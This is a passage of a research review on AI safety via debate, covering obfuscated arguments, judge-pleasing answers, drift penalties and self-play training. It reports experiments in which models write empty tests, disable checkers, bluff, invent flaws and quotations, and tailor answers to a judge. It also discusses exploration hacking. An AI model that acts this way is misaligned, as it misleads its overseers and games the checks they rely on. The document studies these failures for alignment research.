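Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that go badly in debate, including unfair questions, where one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all twenty of its bolts are sound, and half of all bolts are defective. An honest debater who has time to show only nineteen sound bolts leaves the judge thinking the bridge is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and the opponent can maintain that doubt just by not talking about bolts.

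Other questions are unstable. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features have some property, the last feature revealed can always reverse the answer. With some starting beliefs, the judge is very confident after every argument but changes sides each time.

Some questions also have plenty of distractions. A dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to use a turn explaining the solution. Enough of these will exhaust the judge's patience.

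Debate favours true answers more when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, which Barnes hoped in 2025 would often be the case. Each piece then shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, whatever came before it, so both debaters do best by presenting their strongest evidence first. Only one answer is best to give, and it is wrong only to the extent that the unpresented evidence favours one side.

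Debate also ends close to the true answer when no single argument can matter too much. In one version of the game, each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. If the answer is a number between 0 and 1, the error after N rounds is at most 1/2^√N, with √N rounded down. This limit is about 3% after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100.

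These results assume perfect play by debaters who know everything, so they can't show what training would find. They also leave out the pressure to stay consistent. Kovařík and Carey expect this pressure to matter a great deal, because a debater who makes a broad claim commits itself to many smaller ones, as the liar did in the game about the cat photograph. They write that consistency should usually favour whoever describes the true state of the world, but they don't prove this and leave it for later work.

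### Long explanations and honest doubt

The bridge resembles the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew as trees in 2020. Those trees already had around thirty nodes with less than half of each expanded. An expert's own reasoning may be much shorter, because it relies on concepts that a layperson doesn't have. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can show a layperson why in an argument of reasonable length.

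An honest debater may find its answer hard to sustain in terms the judge understands, even if the answer is easy to sustain in the debater's own terms. Translating the answer for the judge can even introduce contradictions, since a simplification that helps with one question may be wrong for the next. An honest debater is also limited to true claims, so it has less freedom than a dishonest one to choose claims that fit together.

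A debater can also lose by being honest about its uncertainty. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says so, and its opponent says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano noticed this and switched to a rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, the honest debater's average penalty is about 0.10 and the overconfident debater's is about 0.18. Debate training that rewards only the share of verdicts won lacks this penalty, so it may teach debaters to sound surer than they are.

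### Saying what the judge would believe

Besides telling the truth or inventing a story of its own, a debater could learn to say whatever the judge would believe. Christiano and colleagues feared that a model answering questions about the guarded diamond might do this. Where people judge correctly, this strategy earns the same reward as honesty, so which one the debater learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some strategies over others that earn the same reward.

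If training favors simple rules, it isn't obvious whether it would favor answering honestly or reporting what people would think. An honest model has to translate what it knows into terms that people understand. A model that can already predict what people would think might skip this translation and report that instead. Debaters have a particular reason to learn to predict the judge, because it helps them win.

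A comment under Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the comparison less one-sided. Most questions have many correct answers that differ in wording, and a model trained on human answers has to pick the wording a person would use. Even an honest model probably needs to understand how people think to do that. Both rules would then require predicting people, so the honest rule loses less by comparison.

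Mistakes in the training signal are a bigger problem for honesty. If people make predictable errors, a model that predicts their answers will reproduce the errors and score better than an honest one. According to a reply in the discussion under *A problem and three ideas*, a related post, the two models would need to score exactly the same, and trainers might come close by judging only when one answer is clearly worse than the other and giving no reward otherwise. Debate training can't easily do this, because it needs verdicts on hard questions.

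Debate has a different defence. The judge's belief matters only after the critic has spoken, and a good critic will correct many of the judge's mistakes. On those questions, answering honestly and saying what the judge would believe lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers where the critic can't help, which includes questions on which the proposer has an obfuscated argument.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to favour honesty directly. In its example, a thief may take a guarded diamond and leave the camera image unchanged. If a model predicts what people believe, its answer will be that the diamond is there whether or not it was stolen, while an honest model's answer will depend on whether it was stolen. Trainers might therefore reward models whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. In debate, the reward depends only on the verdict,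 so it doesn't favour either kind of model when the judge would believe both.

### Whether models prefer truth because it is simpler

Another version of the simplicity argument is that truth compresses well. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out any product, but would have to memorize thousands of unrelated wrong products one by one. Language models learn by predicting text, and better prediction amounts to better compression, so they might become more likely to give true answers than false ones even when both are equally common in the text.

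Krestnikov tested this by training small language models from scratch on maths problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to all the solutions that could have appeared. A model with no preference would give it 50%. Smaller models showed no preference on these problems.

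When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size tested. About half of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the remaining shortfall, but the models showed no preference for the truth.

A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have made truth look much stronger. By this measure, the largest of these models preferred the truth 87% of the time against random errors. But a model can do well on this test just by copying the frequencies in its training data. If the correct answer appears 50% of the time and ten different wrong answers appear 5% of the time each, the correct one wins every comparison.

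Two further experiments failed to show that compression caused the preference. In one, Krestnikov complicated a false rule by having it store between 1 and 64 constants. If models reject falsehoods because they take more information to encode, the correct solution's share should have risen with the number of constants. Instead, it fell slightly, from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64. The simplest of these rules is also an exception to the earlier result, because the 86-million-parameter model preferred the truth even though the falsehood was a single consistent rule. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

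Accuracy did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer it would see. In models with 474 million parameters, the share of correct answers was 54.9% when the wrong answer was random and 43.4% when it depended on a digit in the problem. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The correct solution still got more probability than the specific wrong one in the training data, about 65% against 35%, so the models hadn't just switched to the false answer.

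These models were small and nobody argued with them, so they provide limited evidence about debaters. The results suggest that scattered lies are at a mild disadvantage and that a systematic lie may be about as easy to learn as the truth. A debater that always reasons from the same false rule of physics would pass many consistency tests, but a competent critic could ask about cases where the rule gives an obviously wrong result. This works only if the critic can find such a case, and an obfuscator would choose claims for which nobody can find one.

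### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested whether honesty is an advantage in debates between models. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. The debates covered the 145 questions on which all four debaters had stable views, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and none of the models was trained to debate for the study.

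All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, both in debate and in consultancy, where a single model tries to persuade a judge who can ask it questions. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The size of the advantage didn't simply follow debating skill. In debates where the models took turns, it was relatively small both for o3, by far the strongest debater, and for Gemini, among the weakest.

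The judge's own beliefs could explain much of this. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge tended to agree with the debaters about what is right, they would win more often when defending their own views, even if arguing for the other side took no extra effort. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs, so they can't rule this out.

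When debaters took turns, whoever spoke second won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Kovařík and Carey had suggested treating a large effect of speaking order as a sign that a debate is probably not tracking the truth.

The models also readily gave up their own views to suit a judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, then let it choose which side to defend. The models often chose the side this judge would favor, but rarely abandoned their own view when they were told nothing about the judge. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably make the models more honest. Claude and Gemini switched less often than they did in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

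Finally, the models seemed to write better arguments for views they didn't hold. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its own view and one against, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to include more evidence and to attack the opponent more. Yet these arguments lost more debates, which is hard to explain unless the verdicts depended largely on which side the judge already favoured.

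Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories. This is often true of people, but Carro and colleagues don't know whether it is true of AI models. They also cite research showing that people find lying easier with practice, and debate training could give a model a lot of practice at defending answers it doesn't believe.

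## What the starting policy puts within reach

Debate training can reinforce deception only if the model sometimes tries to deceive. Developers would normally start with a model that earlier training has made fairly honest. When it has to defend an answer, such a model mostly argues for what it believes and rarely tries to obfuscate, so training has few such attempts to reinforce.

This protects mainly against deliberate obfuscation. An honest model can still get a hard question wrong and write a long, sincere argument containing a mistake that neither it nor the critic can find. If such arguments win, training will reinforce them regardless of the model's intent.

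### A penalty for drifting

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on reward alone may exploit errors in whatever assigns the reward. With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs of the new model. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The number β sets the price of drifting.

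At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. So reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every output, which rearranges to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Physicists call the same formula the Boltzmann distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

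Suppose a debater starts with a one in a billion chance of using some obfuscating strategy, and that the strategy earns 0.5 more reward than its other arguments. If the reward is the debater's share of the judge's votes, this is the difference between winning half the votes and winning all of them. The strategy's odds under the best policy depend on β:

| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Odds of using the strategy |
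|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 to 600 million |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 1 to 45,000 |
| 0.04 | 270,000 | 1 to 3,700 |
| 0.03 | 17 million | 1 to 58 |
| 0.02 | 72 billion | 72 to 1 |

The trained debater almost never uses the strategy at β = 0.05 and almost always uses it at β = 0.02. A debater that always used it would have a drift of log(10⁹), or 20.7. The penalty for this drift is 1.04 at β = 0.05, about twice the strategy's gain of 0.5, but only 0.41 at β = 0.02. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β for training on automatically checked answers, which would protect against this strategy, but half that value would not.

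The penalty also affects whether the best policy uses judge exploits or obfuscation more often. In the earlier worked example, ordinary arguments earned 0.5, an exploit the model tried once in a hundred debates earned 0.8, and an obfuscated argument it tried once in a million earned 1.0. At β = 0.05, the best policy uses the exploit in 80% of debates and obfuscation in 0.4%. At β = 0.02, it uses obfuscation in 69% and the exploit in nearly all the rest.

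But the formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. A run of a million debates has only about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion strategy. Lowering β removes the penalty's protection, but the model still has to sample the strategy during training.

The starting policy can matter even without a penalty for moving away from it. In a theoretical analysis, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training without this penalty collapses onto whichever successful strategies were most probable at the start. If honest and obfuscated arguments won equally often, a model that began by arguing honestly would probably keep doing so. It would be less likely to stay honest if obfuscation won more often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness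 to the starting model.

### What the penalty costs

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a drift penalty on a real exploit. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error. The model could therefore get full marks for a wrong solution by writing an empty test, which it never did before training.

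| Training method | Correct solutions | Responses that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Drift penalty under a different prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

These figures are for the prompt the researchers used in training. The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement. The formula gives a reason to expect this, since under it the penalty holds back every rare strategy, including good ones. Developers who want debate to produce better answers than the starting model does have a reason to lower β, but lowering it also makes obfuscation easier to reach.

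The method in the last row might avoid this trade-off. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a prompt that described it as a programmer, but penalised drift only under its default prompt. They suggest that this discouraged cheating under every prompt, so the model had fewer chances to try it and earn reward. Developers could do something similar in debate by penalising changes in how the model answers ordinary questions. It's unclear whether this would limit obfuscation, because an obfuscated argument looks much more like an ordinary answer than an empty test function does.

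### Habits from earlier training

A starting model may have bad habits that its developers haven't noticed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file of code that checked the solution. The models could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Of eight publicly available models, only two learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone.

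The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, contained cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but most learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, while another model reached a cheating rate above 96%. That model cheated by disabling the checker, one of the methods o4-mini had used. A model that had learned to cheat without these examples changed the puzzle's target number instead.

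Khalifa and colleagues kept only the examples whose solutions passed the check, so every successful cheat got through. Similarly, if developers fine-tuned a debater on arguments that had won before, obfuscated arguments would pass the filter, and people checking the data by hand wouldn't find their flaws either.

### Honest models that are bad at honest work

A model can start out honest and still become dishonest because it isn't good enough at defending true answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. If the conclusion didn't follow, the model could bluff by saying that it did, which always earned a reward b. Or it could truthfully say that it didn't and list everything that did follow, which earned a larger reward r, but only if the list was right.

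If the model gets the list right with probability p, honesty earns a higher average reward than bluffing when p × r is greater than b, where r is the reward for a correct list and b is the reward for bluffing. In one comparison, r was 1.39 times b. The original model produced a correct list 66% of the time, so its average reward for honesty was 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 times the reward for bluffing, or slightly less. Another version, with extra training, produced a correct list 77% of the time, which raised the ratio to 1.07, so honesty earned more.

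Both versions were honest on about 95% of these puzzles before the main training. After 160 steps, the original model was honest on 20% to 47% of them in three runs, and the better-prepared model on 78% to 82%. Greater skill may not be the only reason, because the extra training had also taught the better-prepared model to handle puzzles where the conclusion did follow. Learning those pushes an unprepared model towards saying "it follows" on every puzzle.

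In debate, the reward for honesty depends on how often a true answer wins, so an honest disposition won't help a proposer much if another kind of argument wins more reliably. Training can also improve the proposer's honest arguments, but only if this happens before the model stops making them. Bottman and Oblomkov saw some models shift towards bluffing and then recover as their lists got better. When they instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no added reward for improvement, every run below the threshold collapsed.

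The collapsed models' internal activations still encoded the correct answer. On a simpler version of the puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a classifier to the model's activations before training. When applied to models that had since collapsed, the classifier still ranked a puzzle with a valid conclusion above one with an invalid conclusion in 92% to 99% of random pairs. So a model that starts out honest can learn to give answers that its activations show to be false.

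### Prompts that training overrode

Some researchers who train debaters distinguish the initialisation of a run from its core dynamics. The initialisation consists of the starting weights and the debaters' prompts. The core dynamics come mainly from the rules, such as who speaks when and how the judge decides the reward. The rules determine which strategies can last once debaters adopt them, and the initialisation affects which of those strategies training reaches. These researchers are more interested in the rules because they suspect the effects of the initialisation may fade with enough training.

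In the drift formula, a strategy's final probability depends on its reward plus β times the logarithm of its starting probability, so the starting probability matters less as β falls.

Kenton and colleagues tested this by prompting the debaters to mislead the judge. They instructed the proposer to solve the maths problem in its hidden reasoning, plan a subtle mistake, and then present a wrong answer as if it were right. At first it followed these instructions clumsily, making unexplained leaps in logic and once writing in its visible answer, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the instructions and solved the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a proposer with the usual prompt.

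In a further experiment, the critic also had a dishonest prompt, which told it to defend wrong solutions and invent faults in correct ones. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Early in training, the critic often conceded to plainly flawed maths. Late in training, it made up arithmetic errors and bluffed, and the judge believed it. Training didn't correct this, but the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as against an ordinary critic.

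The critic behaved much the same without the dishonest prompt, so its behavior isn't good evidence that the prompt's influence survived training. With its usual prompt and the same weakened judge, it still invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Training overrode this instruction with the standard judge too, and the critic ended up attacking and nitpicking just as it did under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the proposer.

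The effect of the starting prompt faded. A proposer told to be wrong became accurate because accurate answers won, and a critic told to be honest became unfair because attacks won. This is reassuring about a proposer that starts out dishonest, as long as honest answers earn more reward. It also suggests that an honest start may not prevent obfuscation once obfuscation is rewarded.

Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a "relatively mild stress test". The prompt made correct answers less common, but the underlying model could still solve the problems and had never learned to deceive. The proposer had to plant a mistake it knew about, which a good critic could find, and the prompt did not ask for obfuscation.

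### A critic trained to concede

Habits trained into a model's weights may be harder to remove than instructions in a prompt. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested this in a simplified debate where a fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. A critic, Llama 3.1 8B, said whether it agreed with each answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the critic to accept whatever it was told about health, but not about other subjects. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly by itself, so it could have recognised the lies it accepted.

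The original model caught 56% of the lies about health, and the fine-tuned critic caught 8%. After 6,380 steps of reinforcement learning with a judge that never rewarded it for accepting a lie, the fine-tuned critic caught about 74% and was still improving. A critic that had the same training without the earlier fine-tuning reached about 90% much sooner. Reinforcement learning was therefore correcting the fine-tuned critic's habit of accepting these lies, but slowly.

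Weaker judges corrected the fine-tuned critic less. These judges always rewarded the critic for catching a lie, but sometimes also rewarded it for accepting one. The weakest judge rewarded the critic for 90% of the lies it accepted, so catching a lie earned only 0.1 more on average. Honesty was still the best strategy under every judge, but the gap between the fine-tuned critic and the other one widened steadily as the judge got weaker. This could be because the incentive was smaller or because the reward was noisier, and the experiment can't separate the two.

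A critic that concedes too readily makes false answers easier to defend. The proposer then has little need to obfuscate, so the developers may learn little about how it would behave against a better critic. The slow recovery also suggests that a trained habit of honesty could last a long time despite a small incentive to obfuscate, though Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

Their other experiment was closer to full debate training. They fine-tuned a larger model to give wrong answers on every subject, then trained it in both debate roles. On most subjects it recovered nearly all of its original accuracy within 256 steps. But when its prompt told it to answer health questions badly on purpose, it recovered much more slowly on those. The judges usually noticed and penalised the bad answers, so successful deception doesn't explain the slower recovery.

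Brown and colleagues traced it to learning that failed to carry over between subjects. Training only on other subjects restored the health answers almost completely when the instruction was absent, but barely helped when it was present. The model seems to have reasoned about the instruction whenever a health question came up, so what it had learned on other subjects no longer applied. When health questions made up half of the training instead of about 14%, the health answers recovered at the same rate with or without the instruction.

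Pfau hoped that, in debate, models would carry useful behaviour from checkable questions over to ones that are harder to check. This experiment gives a reason for caution, because if a model reasons differently when it notices that nobody can check its answer, it may not apply honest habits learned on checkable questions to the ones where obfuscation would work.

### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

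The protection from a low starting probability depends on whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Researchers have mostly studied this with maths and programming problems. They take a problem that the trained model solves, sample many answers to it from the starting model, and check whether any are correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the models they started from. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched the accuracy of trained models without training, by sampling from the original model in a better way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before a short period of training and right afterwards. Before that training,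 the model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

On this evidence, training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do fairly often. Raising a success rate from one in four to nearly every time is a far smaller change than raising the rate of obfuscated arguments from one in a million to most debates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews a formal argument that these methods make no progress on a problem if the starting model never produces a correct answer.

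That review also calls the wider question unresolved, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that longer training can add some new reasoning ability. Sampling tests also can't show whether a strategy that never appears is very rare or impossible. For example, a test with a thousand samples will almost certainly miss a strategy that appears once in a million attempts.

A model can also reach a rare strategy by learning its parts. Suppose an obfuscated argument needs ten opaque splits in a row, and the starting model makes each split opaque 10% of the time. A complete argument then appears about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each split to 50%, a complete argument appears about once in a thousand attempts, even though the model may never have produced one during earlier training. Training raises the rate this way only if single opaque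 splits earn extra reward, as they can against a weak critic. Developers could therefore learn more by measuring how often the starting model makes a split that the critic can't judge than by waiting for a complete obfuscated argument.

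## Whether self-play reaches the strategies that theory describes

Whether a debater learns a particular strategy in training also depends on its opponent, which is learning at the same time. Most theory about debate describes best play, where neither debater could improve by changing its strategy, but training may leave one or both debaters far from it.

### Best responses, equilibrium and cycling

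A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent. Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither debater gains by changing strategy alone.

Debaters that keep improving against each other don't always settle into an equilibrium. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposer can argue plainly or obfuscate, and that a critic can examine the details or urge the judge to distrust anything too long to check. The proposer wins this often:

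| | Critic examines details | Critic urges distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer argues plainly | 60% | 80% |
| Proposer obfuscates | 90% | 30% |

The proposer does better by obfuscating when the critic examines details. The critic then does better by urging distrust, and the proposer in turn does better by arguing plainly. That leads the critic back to examining details, and the cycle repeats. In the mixed equilibrium, the proposer obfuscates in a quarter of debates and the critic examines details in five out of eight. So even perfect training wouldn't guarantee honesty unless the rules made honest play the equilibrium.

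*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies debate as a repeated two-player game. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. If both players keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But in the example above, a debater could obfuscate about a quarter of the time on average over a whole run, while the version at any given moment either always obfuscates or never does. Developers would normally deploy one version of the model, not the average.

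The efficient methods that Chen and colleagues describe also rely on an oracle, a procedure for finding the statement that would have done best against the opponent's past play. Chen and colleagues count each search as a single unit of time, which leaves out much of the difficulty with obfuscation, the computation needed to find the flaw.

Gradient updates do not search every possible strategy, so training may never find an obfuscating strategy that would win. It may also miss the honest reply that would defeat such a strategy, such as the well-calibrated critic in the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

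### The convergence assumption

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this gap explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. One of the safety case's four main claims is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.

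The claim that self-play reaches the equilibrium strategies that theory describes has three parts. Models that play the equilibrium have to exist at a realistic size, training has to settle at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium has to be close to a global one. At a local equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing slightly, but it might do better with a very different strategy. Developers could support the claim that training has settled by showing that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.

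The third part has much less support. Buhl and colleagues point out that equilibria are quick to compute in games where one player commits first and all the strategies fit in a table. Debate has a player who commits first, and Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a clear advantage because it sees the proposer's answer before replying. But no table could hold everything a language model might write. Buhl and colleagues add that training could be slow to reach the equilibrium if models need enormous arguments to justify what they have learned from experience, and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck before reaching it.

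They think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, but they call this view "mostly a hunch". They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking. The questions they leave for experiments include whether training reliably reaches equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

A developer wants training to be good at finding the best strategies if the rules of debate make honesty the equilibrium, but the same ability would be dangerous if the rules reward obfuscation. A developer who defends debate by saying that training is too weak to find obfuscation but strong enough to reach the honest equilibrium has to explain why honest play is easier to find.

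### A one-billion-parameter test

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct, and the proposer split this claim into subclaims. Stronger models checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

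Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and then trained separately. Guan and Hou updated the critic in each of up to 100 rounds and the proposer in every fifth round, so the proposer had about 20 rounds of updates. They trained the critic directly on the stronger models' verdicts to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. They trained the proposer by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from its starting policy.

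Neither debater clearly improved. The critic's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's reward was mostly negative, and it barely drifted from its starting policy. Guan and Hou got similar results with models of three and eight billion parameters. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies that exploit the critic or convey no information. But their measurements are better evidence that training failed to start than that it reached a bad equilibrium. The proposer barely changed during training, and they acknowledge that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved in much the same way.

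They argue that scale isn't the only cause of the failure, and the problem they identify could affect larger models too. Incoherent subclaims make the final verdicts noisy, which makes it harder for the critic to learn, and an unreliable critic gives the proposer little to learn from. Yet the small models seem to have struggled with the basic task. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

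A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't build either an obfuscated argument or a good honest one. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that a reward with good theoretical properties may teach a weak model nothing, which matters for anyone relying on the convergence assumption. It provides very little evidence about which strategies more capable debaters would learn. Guan and Hou suggest training the critic alone first, on a set of clean subclaims, and letting the two debaters adapt to each other only once the critic's probabilities are reliable.

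### Selecting the best of many debates

Arcadia Alignment avoided the difficulties of training by using best-of-N sampling for both the proposer and the critic. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct after reading a critique. The researchers could simulate a stronger critic by favouring the critiques that lowered this estimate most, and a stronger proposer by favouring the solutions that the judge still rated highest after critique. In some debates they also sampled 20 replies to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

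The 28 main questions covered programming, formal proofs and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement. With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate, even as the judge's confidence in them rose. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary, unselected critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and proofs.

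Choosing the strongest critiques or replies made almost no further difference to accuracy, although having a reply at all helped on programming and the grid puzzles and hurt on proofs. The pattern also held on questions the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got wrong.

The effect varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding a number for which the program failed. In one case, a program used a made-up formula to calculate how long a random walk would take. In an ordinary critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched all of them, which left the judge thinking the program was 59% likely to be correct. In a selected critique, the critic said that the formula gave 6 where the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge was right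 to reject the program, but the right answer was 5, so selection had found a convincing counterexample that contained an error.

According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's estimate over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while looking for the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming questions with a reply. Much of the critic's value may therefore have come from making the judge's estimate less noisy, and little from adversarial play.

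Arcadia Alignment calls its result on critic selection inconclusive. Selecting more strongly from a fixed set of critiques makes the measurements noisier, so the experiment couldn't detect a small benefit. The main experiment also had only 1,400 solutions, so it provides almost no evidence about rare strategies.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. In preliminary runs, they trained a proposer against frozen critics, which didn't learn during the run, and got results similar to or worse than training with no critic at all. They mention these runs only briefly and give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than their main experiments.

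The two results may differ because reinforcement learning optimises the proposer much more than best-of-N does. Best-of-N treats each question separately, whereas in reinforcement learning a proposer that finds a blind spot in the critic can exploit it in thousands of later debates. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any such source.

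In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs. A critic proposed a test that each program might fail, and an external check decided whether it did. With a frozen critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, which the model learned to avoid.

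Better criticism made less difference to the programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the final scores were 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of two problems. When the researchers trained a model to write short biographies, the frozen critic led to slightly higher factual precision, but only because the model wrote fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect facts per biography, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 when the critic kept learning. The critic also had to satisfy an external check, so unlike a critic in debate, it couldn't win by sounding convincing.

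*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its critic is a model that scores attempts directly, without arguing before a judge. When the critic was frozen, its scores rose steeply during training while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero. Training the critic more beforehand didn't prevent this, but updating it on the latest attempts did.

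The quality of the frozen critic may matter as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates without training and found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. Debate helped in three of the five pairings reported. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than Arcadia Alignment's judges, while Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics may have had less of an advantage over their judges.

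Training the critic may also help for a reason unrelated to having a tougher opponent. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both roles, so practice at finding mistakes could have improved the proposer's own solutions. Their full debate training raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points over training without an opponent, and Arcadia Alignment might not have noticed a benefit that small.

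These results could all be right if an ordinary critic is good enough at first but becomes less useful as the proposer adapts to it. Researchers could test this by training the same proposer, with the same judge, separately against a frozen critic, a critic that is updated occasionally and a critic that is trained throughout.

### Play between checkpoints

In self-play, a steady win rate doesn't show whether the debaters are still learning, because both could be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and matched proposers against critics from 5% of the run's length earlier and later.

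Later proposers won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against a given proposer only for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. The proposer's accuracy on new problems also levelled off at about 40%.

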